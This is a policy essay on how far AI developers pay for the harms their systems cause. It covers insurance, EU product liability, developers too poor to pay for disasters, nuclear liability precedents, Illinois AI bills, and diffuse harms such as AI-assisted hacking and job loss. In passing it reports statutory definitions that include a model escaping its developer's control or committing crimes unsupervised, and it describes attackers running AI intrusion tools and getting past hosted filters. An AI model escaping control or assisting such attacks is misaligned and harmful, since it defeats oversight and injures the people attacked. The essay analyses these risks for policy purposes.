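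**Insurers cover AI without charging for it.** Businesses buy insurance against lawsuits, professional mistakes and cyberattacks, and insurers wrote most of these policies without mentioning AI. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) call this "silent coverage" and say that most of the risk from AI agents now falls under it, unpriced. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought that their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

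When a business has silent coverage, its victims may be compensated in full, but the people who decide how much AI to use bear little of the cost. Suppose a business takes on agents that add $10,000 a year of expected harm, and its insurer doesn't ask about AI. If the insurer eventually spreads that cost over 1,000 policyholders, the business pays only about $10 of it. The business therefore buys more agents than it should, and the developer sells more.

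Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. The business then bears the cost itself, which improves its incentives as long as it can pay. Its victims may be worse off, since a small firm without cover may have no money to compensate them. Trout and colleagues want insurers to write policies that cover AI explicitly, with premiums based on tests of each system. Several contributors to their report work for insurers or a company that sells AI insurance, so they stand to gain from such a market. But Trout and colleagues also recommend excluding, for now, losses that arise when an AI model provider itself fails, because one failure could hit many policyholders at once. Businesses would then be uninsured against flaws in the underlying model, which they are least able to prevent.

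### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. A person whom a defective product injures doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Three of the five questions become easier for her:

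- **The loss.** Damages now extend to medically recognized psychological harm and to the destruction of personal data, as well as to death, physical injury and damaged property.
- **The proof.** A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if it refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.
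- **The contract.** A company can't limit or exclude this liability in its terms of service.

The maker also stays responsible for defects that arise after the sale through updates or further learning, as long as it still controls the product. A developer whose model forms part of another company's product can be liable alongside that company.

The directive still has some large gaps. Businesses can't claim under it, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses. If a thief empties a family's bank account by hijacking the AI agent that pays its bills, the directive probably gives the family no claim against the developer. It also excludes free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Information doesn't count as a product, so developers may argue that the directive doesn't cover a chatbot's bad advice, which would matter in cases like the Raines'.

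The directive works only through national laws, which each member state has to pass by the same date. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't rely on the directive when suing a private company, though courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Models already on sale stay under the old rules, so the directive will change what developers pay only gradually.

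### How much developers pay

No public figures show what share of these harms developers pay for, so this estimate is a judgment. If half of the families of users who die sue, half of those collect, and the average payment is $4 million, the developer pays an expected $1 million per death. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they price small changes in the risk of death. By that measure, the developer pays a tenth of the harm. Legal costs and lost customers might double its share.

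| Harm | Developer's probable share | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Copying pirated books | All or more, for the books covered | Some books did not qualify |
| Death or serious injury of a user | 10–30% | Few suits, disputed causes, low damages |
| Losses caused through a business customer | 10–40% | Liability caps and unpriced insurance |
| Injury to a stranger through a user's crime | Under 10% | Proof, and courts that blame only the criminal |

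A quarter is a reasonable working estimate for the class as a whole, though the true figure could be a tenth or a half. A large verdict against OpenAI or widespread use of the European rules would raise it.

In the earlier numerical example, with a total harm of 40 per unit, a developer that paid for a quarter of the harm would grow to 9 units instead of the best 6. Net benefit would be 135 instead of 180. If a filter then halved all the harm, the developer would grow only to 9.5 units, and this expansion would reduce net benefit by about 6, compared with a safety gain of 180. So for harms like these, offsetting wastes little of the safety gain. The larger loss arises because the developer paid for so little of the harm that it grew too far before the filter arrived.

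## Disasters that cost more than a developer can pay

Anthropic could afford $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, but a large enough disaster would cost more than any developer owns. The size of a court award would then hardly matter. Shareholders normally risk only the money they put in. If the company can't pay its debts, it goes bankrupt, and the victims share what is left with its other creditors, often after lenders whose loans are secured by its property. Insurance can provide more money, but only up to the policy's limit. Lawyers and economists call a company that can't pay for the harm it might do **judgment-proof**.

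### The part of the loss that counts

Suppose a developer's systems have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost is $1 billion a year. If the developer's assets and insurance come to $50 billion, its expected payment is only $50 million a year. The other $950 million, 95 percent of the expected harm, goes unpaid even if the developer admits responsibility, loses every lawsuit and hands over everything it has.

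The unpaid share depends on how large the disaster is:

| Cost of the disaster | Most the developer can pay | Unpaid share |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | None |
| $100 billion | $50 billion | 50% |
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | 95% |
| $10 trillion | $50 billion | 99.5% |

These unpaid shares are minimums, because victims still have to win their cases. Courts may make developers pay for only a quarter of the harm from ordinary injuries. If they did the same after the $100 billion disaster, the developer would pay for half of it only if the victims were unusually lucky.

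Suppose each unit of scale in the earlier numerical example adds a 1 in 25,000 chance of the $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is then $40 million a year per unit, and the best scale is 6. But the developer expects to pay only $2 million per unit, so it grows to a scale of 9.8. Net benefit is $108 million a year instead of $180 million.

If a filter then halves the danger, the developer grows only to 9.9, because it was already almost as large as it wanted to be, and nearly all of the safety gain remains. The difficulty is getting the developer to build the filter. The filter is worth about 194 to society as a whole but only about 10 to the developer, so the developer would refuse to spend 20 on it.

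A developer may hold back for other reasons, such as conscience or its own safety framework, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. There is then more to offset. If the developer had stayed at 6 units until it had the filter and then grown to 9.9, the expansion would bring 80 in benefits and cause 78 in harm, nearly all of it unpaid. The public would gain almost nothing, whereas stopping at 8 would have left it 20 better off.

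Because a developer can pay only what it has, it also has no financial reason to make a very large disaster smaller. A safeguard that held the $1 trillion disaster to $100 billion would cut expected harm by $900 million a year but save the developer nothing, since either disaster would take everything it has. Removing a 1 in 100 chance of a $5 billion accident would cut expected harm by only $50 million a year, but the developer would save all of it. A company that chose its safety projects to reduce its own bills would work on the smaller accident.

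However, the possibility of bankruptcy also slightly encourages precautions. If a company went bankrupt, it would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway, so they effectively cost it a little less than their price. Trout notes that in theory this could lead to too much care. But with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the discount is a tenth of one percent.

Studies of pollution suggest that companies respond to these incentives. Trout cites strong evidence that firms too poor to pay for environmental damage take less care. Trout also cites Judson Boomhower's study of oil drilling, which found that compulsory insurance improved environmental outcomes.

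### What developers could pay

The leading developers have quickly become much more valuable. In mid-2025, Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion and OpenAI's at $300 billion. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $900 billion, overtaking OpenAI for the first time, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are each worth more than a trillion dollars and have net assets of hundreds of billions.

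A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. A company could not raise nearly that much after a catastrophe, because its share price would fall just when it needed to sell shares. Trout points out that most of a start-up's assets are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, such as its algorithms, brand and employees' knowledge. The employees can leave, and California, where many of them work, does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor.

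BP has paid more than $60 billion over many years for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and it survived. So $50 billion seems a fair guess for what OpenAI or Anthropic could pay, though either might manage two or three times as much if investors kept funding it. A company the size of Alphabet might be able to pay $300 billion, which would still leave 70 percent of a $1 trillion disaster unpaid.

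Insurance adds little to what a developer can pay. Developers don't publish their policies, but the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new kinds of AI risk. One of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Trout estimates that even the best-insured companies, such as airlines and nuclear operators, can buy no more than about $20 billion of cover by combining several policies. American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital to meet all their risks, so a $1 trillion disaster would use up nearly all of it.

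Existing insurance policies would probably pay much less than their limits in a disaster. Trout says they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. These exclusions include several of the disasters people fear most from AI. Policies also cap the payment for any single claim at much less than the total cover.

Trout nevertheless concludes that competition and overconfidence are bigger problems for the industry than judgment-proofness. The large technology companies could pay $20 billion, and Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. Trout chose $20 billion because the article is about what insurers can fix. The conclusion is reasonable for losses of that size, but every developer would be judgment-proof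 against a loss of $1 trillion.

### Rescue and ruin

A company may expect to lose less than its assets if it thinks the government will rescue it. Economists sometimes call this **charity hazard**. Suppose the developer in the first example thinks there is a 50% chance that the government would take over its debts and keep it running. Its expected payment would then fall from $50 million a year to $25 million.

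Governments can help in ways that look less like a bailout, such as paying for the emergency response, compensating the victims, or giving the company cheap loans and contracts afterwards. Relief for victims is welcome, but it only shifts the unpaid costs from them to taxpayers.

Trout thinks the government would rescue a developer only if a disaster were large enough to force it to act and it considered the industry too important to lose. The second condition looks increasingly likely, since American administrations of both parties have treated AI as vital to security and growth. But after OpenAI's finance chief suggested in November 2025 that a federal guarantee could help pay for data centers, and then withdrew the remark, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout. In 2026 OpenAI proposed that the government take a 5 percent stake in the company,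 as discussed in *Illinois Mandates Third-Party Audits of Frontier Labs*, a podcast from CSIS, a Washington research center. A stake would give the public a share of the profits, but the government would also lose money if OpenAI failed.

A government rescue is far from certain. Trout notes that an AI disaster might provoke a crackdown instead, and that the government seems to have given little help to the companies responsible for Deepwater Horizon.

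The prospect of bankruptcy strengthens owners' incentive to avoid a disaster, because they would lose the company's future profits as well as its present assets. If Anthropic's owners stood to lose all $900 billion in the $1 trillion disaster, their expected loss would be $900 million a year, close to the $1 billion of expected harm. Employees who hold shares would also lose money, though they could take their skills to another company. On this reasoning, owners whose shares are worth enough have almost as much reason to avoid a disaster as if they had to pay for it.

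But a company can also fail by falling behind its rivals. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose model Trout describes, find that firms take extra care, sometimes too much, when lawsuits are the main threat to their survival. When poor profits are the main threat, firms take even less care than you would expect from their limited assets. Trout believes poor profits are the main threat to most AI start-ups. Suppose that waiting a few months for a better safeguard would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster but raise the chance of losing the market to a rival by 1 in 100. Waiting would save Anthropic's owners $900 million in expected losses from the disaster but add $9 billion in expected losses from losing the market.

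Fear of bankruptcy also does little to limit the size of a disaster, because once the damage is enough to bankrupt a developer, its owners lose nothing more if the damage grows. That fear probably does make developers more careful about accidents just large enough to bankrupt them.

### What happened with nuclear power

The nuclear industry faced the same problem in the 1950s. American insurers would offer at most $60 million of cover for a reactor, and companies were unwilling to build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped the total at $560 million. Congress later replaced most of the government's money with the industry's. The act now has three parts:

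- **Private insurance.** Each reactor site must carry $500 million of cover.
- **An industry pool.** If the damage is greater, the operators of every large reactor in the country pay up to about $166 million per reactor, whoever caused the accident. With about 95 reactors, this comes to nearly $16 billion.
- **A cap.** The operators owe nothing beyond those two sums, a little over $16 billion in all. Congress has promised to do whatever is necessary to compensate the remaining victims, which could mean charging the industry more or using public money.

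The pool does much more to compensate victims than to encourage safety. In an accident that cost $160 billion, the operator of a single reactor would pay $166 million into the pool, or about a tenth of one percent of the harm. It would also lose the reactor. The other operators would pay most of the pool's $16 billion, which gives them a reason to watch each other. But Trout notes that they formed an effective body to police themselves only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, four years after Congress created the pool. Operators also pay much the same whether or not their plants are safe.

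Nobody has tested the upper layers. Three Mile Island, the worst accident at an American commercial reactor, cost insurers about $71 million.

Japan chose unlimited liability instead. Under a 1961 law, a nuclear operator had to pay for all the harm from an accident, whether or not it was at fault, but needed to hold only 120 billion yen (about $1.5 billion in 2011) in insurance or other security for a large plant. In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Private insurers did not cover earthquakes and tsunamis, so the government paid the 120 billion yen under a separate agreement.

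In 2023 the Japanese government estimated the total cost of the Fukushima nuclear disaster at 23.4 trillion yen, about $160 billion at the time. Compensation accounted for 9.2 trillion yen and dismantling the plant for 8 trillion, and most of the rest was for cleaning up the surrounding land. The security the law had required was about 0.5% of the total.

TEPCO could not pay, and the government did not let it fail. The government set up a fund to give TEPCO interest-free loans for compensation, and in 2012 it paid 1 trillion yen for a majority of the voting shares. TEPCO and the other nuclear companies repay the fund over decades, largely from customers' electricity bills. Taxes pay for storing contaminated soil. The government hopes to cover much of the clean-up by selling its TEPCO shares at a profit, but it may never be able to. The old shareholders kept their shares, which lost most of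 their value.

TEPCO had unlimited liability for Fukushima and ended up paying over time, with public credit and help from its competitors and customers. The American cap, set by the Price-Anderson Act, would have limited the industry's obligation to about $16 billion. Fukushima cost more than six times that, even without the cost of dismantling the plant, which the Act doesn't cover. Unlimited liability did raise more money from TEPCO than a cap would have, but mainly because the government kept the company in business.

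### Two bills in Illinois

No American law caps liability for AI disasters the way the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear accidents. A developer that causes a catastrophe is liable under ordinary accident law for as much as it can pay. In February 2026 Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, a bill that would have gone much further than the nuclear cap.

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million of computing to train. It defined a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that such a model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an act by the model itself that would be a crime if a human did it. A developer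 would owe nothing for such a harm unless the developer caused it intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow the protocol before release and publish a report on each new model. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or letting a federal agency test its models.

Under the bill, a developer that carelessly enabled $900 million of damage could have owed all of it, while one that carelessly enabled $1.1 billion could have owed nothing. The bill's protection would also have made the most difference for disasters a developer could afford. It would have raised the unpaid share of the $1 trillion disaster from 95 percent to 100 percent, whereas a developer might otherwise have paid for a $5 billion disaster in full.

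OpenAI supported the bill, and Anthropic opposed it. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that an OpenAI spokesperson argued the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." The Illinois General Assembly's record of *SB3444* (2026) lists several extended deadlines and no vote. On May 22 the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee. OpenAI's Chris Lehane later said that the company's blanket support had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

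Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. From 2028, companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours and pay for a yearly independent audit. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the act gives victims no new right to sue.

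SB 315 and the laws in California and New York may make disasters less likely, but they add almost nothing to what a developer would pay for one. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California's law lost its liability provisions before it passed.

The three states share a nearly identical definition of **catastrophic risk**. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve one of the following:

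- help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder, fraud or theft, that the model carries out without human supervision;
- a model that escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that was already public and from lawful activity by the federal government. Its threshold is far below the most a leading developer could pay. A $2 billion cyberattack would count as a catastrophe, and any of the leading developers could pay for it. So the definition identifies disasters that deserve special precautions, but it would be a poor guide to which ones a developer can't afford.

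### Should the law limit what developers owe?

Supporters of a cap on liability argue that unlimited liability could keep useful systems off the market, particularly when developers collect only part of the benefits. As an earlier example showed, a developer that collects half of the benefits should ideally pay for half of the harm. But a cap is a crude way to achieve this, because the developer still pays in full for small accidents and pays for only a small fraction of the harm from the largest ones, even though the benefits it fails to collect don't depend on how bad an accident is.

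A better argument is that a cap can be part of a bargain. Under Price-Anderson, the industry got a limit on its losses, and victims got a guaranteed fund and, in the most serious accidents, didn't have to prove fault. Insurers can't offer unlimited cover, so a cap makes it easier for them to commit money. Trout credits the act with drawing in more private insurance, and has argued elsewhere for AI liability that is limited but strict and falls on the developer alone. Victims also lose little from a cap that is higher than what the company could have paid.

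SB 3444, by contrast, set the liability cap at zero and created no fund for victims. The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that highly dangerous activities usually carry strict liability, so protecting every developer that didn't cause harm intentionally or recklessly sets a very low standard. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible," because it would give developers near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

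A liability cap is also a subsidy, since someone else bears the harm above it. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, doubts that the public should underwrite private risks from a technology that, unlike vaccines, doesn't clearly provide a public good. Some of the people bearing an AI developer's risk would also live abroad and have no vote on the cap.

How much this matters depends on the probability of disaster. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office valued the Price-Anderson cap at about $600,000 per reactor per year, because severe accidents are rare. The gap in the $1 trillion example has an expected cost of $950 million a year if the annual chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, but $9.5 million if it is 1 in 100,000. Nuclear engineers could estimate the odds from decades of operating records, but AI developers release new models every few months, and an estimate for one model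 may not hold for the next.

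## Harms spread thinly or never given a price

AI can do damage that leaves nobody in a position to sue, unlike a reactor meltdown, where everybody knows who ran the reactor and most victims know what happened to them. The loss may be too small to interest a lawyer, it may reach the victim through a chain of other companies, or it may fall on something nobody owns, such as trust in the news. These harms fail at least one of the first three of the five questions about whether a victim can collect, so the developer pays almost nothing for them, however rich it is.

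### Hacking, a little at a time

Japan has kept one of the clearest records of the wave of hacking in autumn 2026. Companies there must report any leak of personal data to a government body, the Personal Information Protection Commission, within three to five days. The Commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorized access a month from April to June. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September, and 830 more arrived in the first 16 days of October. The total since April 1 was 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. The breaches exposed about 260 million records, twice Japan's population, because many people lost data more than once. The count excludes banks and telephone companies. *Double Trouble* (2026), Nippon.com's summary of the figures, links many of the breaches to AI tools, but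 the figures do not show how many.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers take programs that security testers wrote, such as Artex, which uses AI agents to find a way into a network. They run these programs on cheap models that anyone can download, or on commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. In the United States, such campaigns had begun by October, according to the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) ("super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI). The federal cybersecurity agency has responded to "numerous" such attacks, Skinner reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

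A victim of one of these attacks would find it very hard to get compensation from the developer of the AI model. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that on November 13 attackers broke into KARTE, a service that the Japanese company Plaid runs for other businesses, and that the breach affected about 2,200 companies. The people whose details leaked were customers of businesses that used KARTE, and they had probably never heard of it. If the attackers used AI, a victim would have to find out who they were and which model they used, then show that the attack would have failed without it. Her loss might be only a leaked email address and a few evenings spent changing passwords.

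A class action can pool thousands of small claims, but it still needs a defendant. Courts have occasionally helped victims who could not identify one. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California considered the case of women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage that caused cancer in some of the daughters. The women could not tell which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court let them collect from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. The same rule would at least make an AI developer's liability rise with its scale. But the pills were all alike, whereas AI models differ in their safeguards, so dividing the cost of hacking by market share would charge a developer with good safeguards for the damage done with a model that has none.

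Injured people may also be unable to collect from some developers. Weil (2024), who favors liability, notes in *The limits of liability* that it is hard to enforce a judgment against a foreign developer with few assets in the country where the injury happened. He adds that strict liability in one country may drive development to another, and suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments.

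The total losses are large. *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK*, commissioned by the British technology ministry (DSIT), puts the average cost of a significant attack on a business at almost £195,000 and the national cost at £14.7 billion a year. That is a little over £200 per person. The national figure covers all cyberattacks, most of which would happen without AI. If AI tools raised it by a tenth, the extra cost would be about £1.5 billion a year in Britain alone.

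American figures are narrower. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints of online crime that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 percent of all reported losses, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*. The bureau thinks the AI figure may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. A complaint can mention AI only if the victim noticed it. The average loss was about $40,000, which is not trivial, but few of these victims could prove which model the swindler used or that the fraud would have failed without it.

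Cyberattacks also burden people who are never hacked, because everybody needs more protection. Richard Horne, the head of the British agency, said that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux operating system's developers had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Every organization that uses the software has to test and install those updates. Some of this work has lasting value, since a fixed flaw is gone for good, and AI helps to find and fix flaws as well as exploit them. But the agency's David Chismon expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term.

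Victims' own carelessness causes some of the damage. The British agency thinks good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. Making developers pay for everything would therefore give companies less reason to secure their systems. But the customers whose data leaks cannot secure those systems, and at present neither the careless company nor the developer pays them much.

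A developer that hosts its model, such as Anthropic with Fable 5, has a reason to open it to more people when its filter improves. Each hacking request that gets past the filter hurts the developer's reputation a little and may lead to a difficult conversation with the government, but the developer pays hardly any damages. It can at least close an account that a criminal has bought from a reseller. A developer that publishes a model for download can neither filter requests nor close accounts, and it pays nothing for the harm that follows.

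### Losses one step removed

In 1972 the English Court of Appeal decided the case of a steelmaker that lost power because contractors carelessly dug through a cable. The court awarded £368 for damage to the metal in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on it. It awarded nothing for the £1,767 profit the factory would have made on four more batches before the power came back. Courts in England and most American states generally refuse to compensate a purely financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property.

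Judges worry that without the rule, one careless act could bankrupt almost anybody. A cut cable can shut down a factory, and its suppliers, the café across the road and the café's baker then lose income too. The rule also has an economic justification. If a carmaker shuts down for a month, some buyers wait and others choose another brand, whose workers earn overtime. The carmaker's suppliers lose more than the country does, so a court that awarded every lost profit and ignored the rivals' gains would make the defendant pay for more than the country's loss.

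But some knock-on losses fall on the economy as a whole. In 2025 hackers stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for weeks. The attack took 0.17 percent off Britain's output for September, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime*. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the company, according to *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy*, a paper from the London defense institute RUSI. Nobody has shown that AI played an important part. Even if it had, a seat supplier that lost a month's orders would have had no claim against the AI's developer, because none of its own property was damaged.

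The largest estimate of such losses for AI comes from the insurance report by Trout and colleagues. In their worst case, a catastrophe with only about $100 billion of direct damage reduces output by several trillion dollars, because it sets off a slowdown that insurers worsen by suddenly withdrawing cover. Trout and colleagues compare this with the months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the collapse of terrorism insurance froze construction and grounded aircraft.

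Suppose the lost output comes to $3 trillion. A developer that can pay $50 billion would cover half of the direct damage but only 1.6 percent of the whole loss. Even with unlimited money, it would owe about $100 billion under the usual rules, or 3 percent of the whole loss. Raising a developer's insurance limits would therefore do little to cover the rest.

The $3 trillion also depends on how others respond to the accident. In 2002, Congress revived terrorism insurance by promising to share the losses. If a government had a similar promise ready, the same accident would cause a much smaller slowdown, so it is debatable how much of the slowdown to blame on the developer.

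Forecasts of knock-on losses are rough, even for well-understood services. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the consultancy KPMG estimated for the British government that a three-day failure of online banking would cost between £5.5 million and £231 million, a 42-fold range. KPMG put the cost of a week-long attack on the railways at up to £1.8 billion.

Legislatures can change the rule. After the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which lets people recover profits lost because a spill damaged natural resources, even resources they don't own. A hotel can claim for empty rooms even if no oil touched the building. No comparable law covers AI.

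Weil also proposes punishing near misses to address harms whose damages would be too large to collect. If a developer has to pay for a small accident that could easily have been a huge one, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger danger. He concedes that this fails where small accidents are unlikely to come first. It also works only if the law recognizes the small accident, so it would be of little use for the next group of harms.

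### Things that nobody owns

A candidate shown taking a bribe in a faked video can sue for defamation if she can find whoever made it. The voters who believed the video can't sue anyone, because the harm is to the election, a shared interest that isn't anyone's property. Weil thinks misinformation and election interference are unlikely to give rise to a liability claim.

Fakes do damage beyond the false beliefs they create, because once people know how easy it is to fake a recording, a politician can dismiss a real one as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend. It works even if no one has made a fake of that politician, so there is no particular image, user or model to blame.

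Governments can damage public life with AI too, for instance by watching their critics more cheaply. Weil points out that the law shields many governments from lawsuits, and that officials respond more to political pressure than to damages that taxpayers would pay. Liability would also restrain a developer less if a government had taken it over.

Skills are a more complicated case, because a person who lets her skills decline bears most of the harm herself. In *Cognitive Debt*, a preliminary theoretical paper, Meng (2026) tries to identify the part that falls on others. In the model, a worker's normal output is her unaided ability multiplied by a factor that grows with her use of AI. Her ability fades with time and recovers when she works things out herself or practices deliberately. Work that she could not have checked builds up as a "debt", which reduces her output when the AI fails.

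Suppose a worker with an ability of 100 starts leaving most of her thinking to an AI that triples her output. Over some years her ability falls to 40. On a normal day she still produces 120, more than before, so she has no reason to regret the change. But when the AI is down or badly wrong, she produces at most 40.

If this happened to one worker, a colleague could step in. Meng argues that three costs fall on others when it happens to most workers:

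- **Failures come together.** People who use the same few models make the same mistakes on the same day.
- **Fewer people can check.** Everyone relies on somebody being able to spot an error, and that ability shrinks.
- **Standards of output rise.** If most people produce 120, an employer may penalize the one who produces 100 unaided, so she turns to AI as well.

In Meng's model, each year without a failure leads people to think failures are rare, so they rely on AI more, which makes the next failure more likely and more damaging. Meng proposes a tax on AI use that rises with the ratio of "debt" to ability in the whole population.

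Much of this follows from the assumptions. The model assumes that people's abilities fade when they use AI and that AI gets worse as people rely on it more, whereas actual AI systems have improved quickly while their use has grown rapidly. The main experimental support is a trial in which consultants who used AI did worse than those who didn't on a task beyond the AI's abilities. That shows people trusting AI too much on one occasion, not losing a skill over years. The mechanism is plausible for pilots, radiologists and programmers, but nobody yet knows how large the harm is, and a tax based on a population's "debt" would require a way to measure that debt.

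As with the tracing method in the earlier example, a developer has no financial reason to build safeguards against these harms, and having them gives it no financial reason to expand. A hidden mark that lets newspapers recognize AI-made images would protect the public but save the developer no money.

### Help given to rivals

A developer's choices also affect how dangerous other developers' systems are. Weil gives the example of a leading developer that publishes details of a model and its training. Weaker companies use the details to catch up, and the leaders respond by moving faster and taking less care. If another company then causes an accident, Weil thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold the first company responsible.

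How much harm the disclosure does depends on how much of their own harm the other developers pay for. If a company pays for all the harm it causes and gains nothing merely by beating its competitors, it is already at its best scale. A little more scale would add as much harm as benefit, so a small change in either direction does almost no net damage. But if it pays for only a quarter of its harm, or gains from winning a race, it is already too large, and each further unit does more harm than good. When one developer leaves some of its harm unpaid, another's otherwise harmless publication therefore leads to more unpaid harm.

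Published methods also make AI cheaper for everyone, and the company that published them collects little of that value. Weil notes that safety research is a public good in the economists' sense, because one company's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others, and it is hard to keep them from using it. Companies therefore do too little safety research. Liability alone cannot fix this, because it makes companies pay for harm but doesn't reward them for helping others avoid it. Weil suggests prizes and subsidies.

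When a developer shares a safety method, such as a cheap way of aligning AI systems, the companies that receive it may also all use it to get more performance at the old level of risk. The developer pays nothing for that expansion and may never know how much of the gain went into safety.

### Jobs and prices

Losing a job to a machine can hurt someone more than having their bank account robbed, but economists generally leave it out when they add up external costs. An example shows why. Suppose a bookkeeper charges a shop $500 to do its accounts and could earn $400 in the same time at other work. An AI agent can now do the job at a running cost of $100, and its developer charges $150. The shop gains $350 and the developer gains $50. The bookkeeper moves to the other work and loses $100, so together the three are $300 better off.

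The bookkeeper's loss is real, but it reached her through a price. She lost the extra that the shop used to pay her, and the shop gained that amount along with the rest of its saving. Economists call this a **pecuniary externality**. A factory's smoke is different, because nobody gains the health that the neighbors lose. If the developer had to pay the bookkeeper $100 for every set of accounts, it would have to charge at least $200. A small shop willing to pay up to $180 would then go without accounts that cost only $100 to produce.

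This reasoning assumes that the bookkeeper finds other work. If she finds none, and her free time is worth nothing to her, she loses the whole $500 while the others gain $400, so the three of them together are $100 worse off. That $100 is the cost of the computing that replaced her labor, which now goes unused. The shop and the developer have no reason to notice this loss.

Taxes can have a similar effect. Suppose the government takes $125 of the bookkeeper's $500, and she would do the job for anything above $375. The shop would still replace her with an agent that cost $450 to run, because it compares that cost with the full $500 it pays her. As Faivre and Cen note, payroll taxes apply only to human labor, so a company that automates a job can also reduce its tax bill. The government then has less money for pensions and health care, and other taxpayers make up the difference.

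Faivre and Cen also mention work by Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that layoffs caused by AI reduce demand. Each company saves the wages of the people it lays off, but those people then buy less from other companies. On this view, a tax on automation would correct a real external cost. The size of that cost depends on whether the people who gain from the savings spend them instead, which they may do slowly or not at all.

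Nobody can buy insurance against the disappearance of an occupation, so a 50-year-old translator bears nearly all of that risk herself. Most people would pay something to avoid it, but the price of AI translation does not include that sum. Efficiency calculations also count $100 the same whether it belongs to the translator or to a shareholder, and many people who accept the rest of the calculation would reject that.

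Electricity bills near data centers include both kinds of loss. Faivre and Cen report that the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect their bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centers. When more buyers push up the price of power, households lose what power stations gain. But if the utility builds lines for data centers that then use less power than they promised, the unneeded lines waste real resources, and other customers may have to pay for them. Ohio's regulator has responded by requiring large data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

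So most of what workers lose to AI doesn't count as unpaid harm for the claim about offsetting, though it may well justify helping them. The harms that count are long unemployment, lost tax revenue and missing insurance. They would be small if displaced people moved quickly into other jobs, and very large if AI replaced people in most kinds of work at once.

### One rule for every industry

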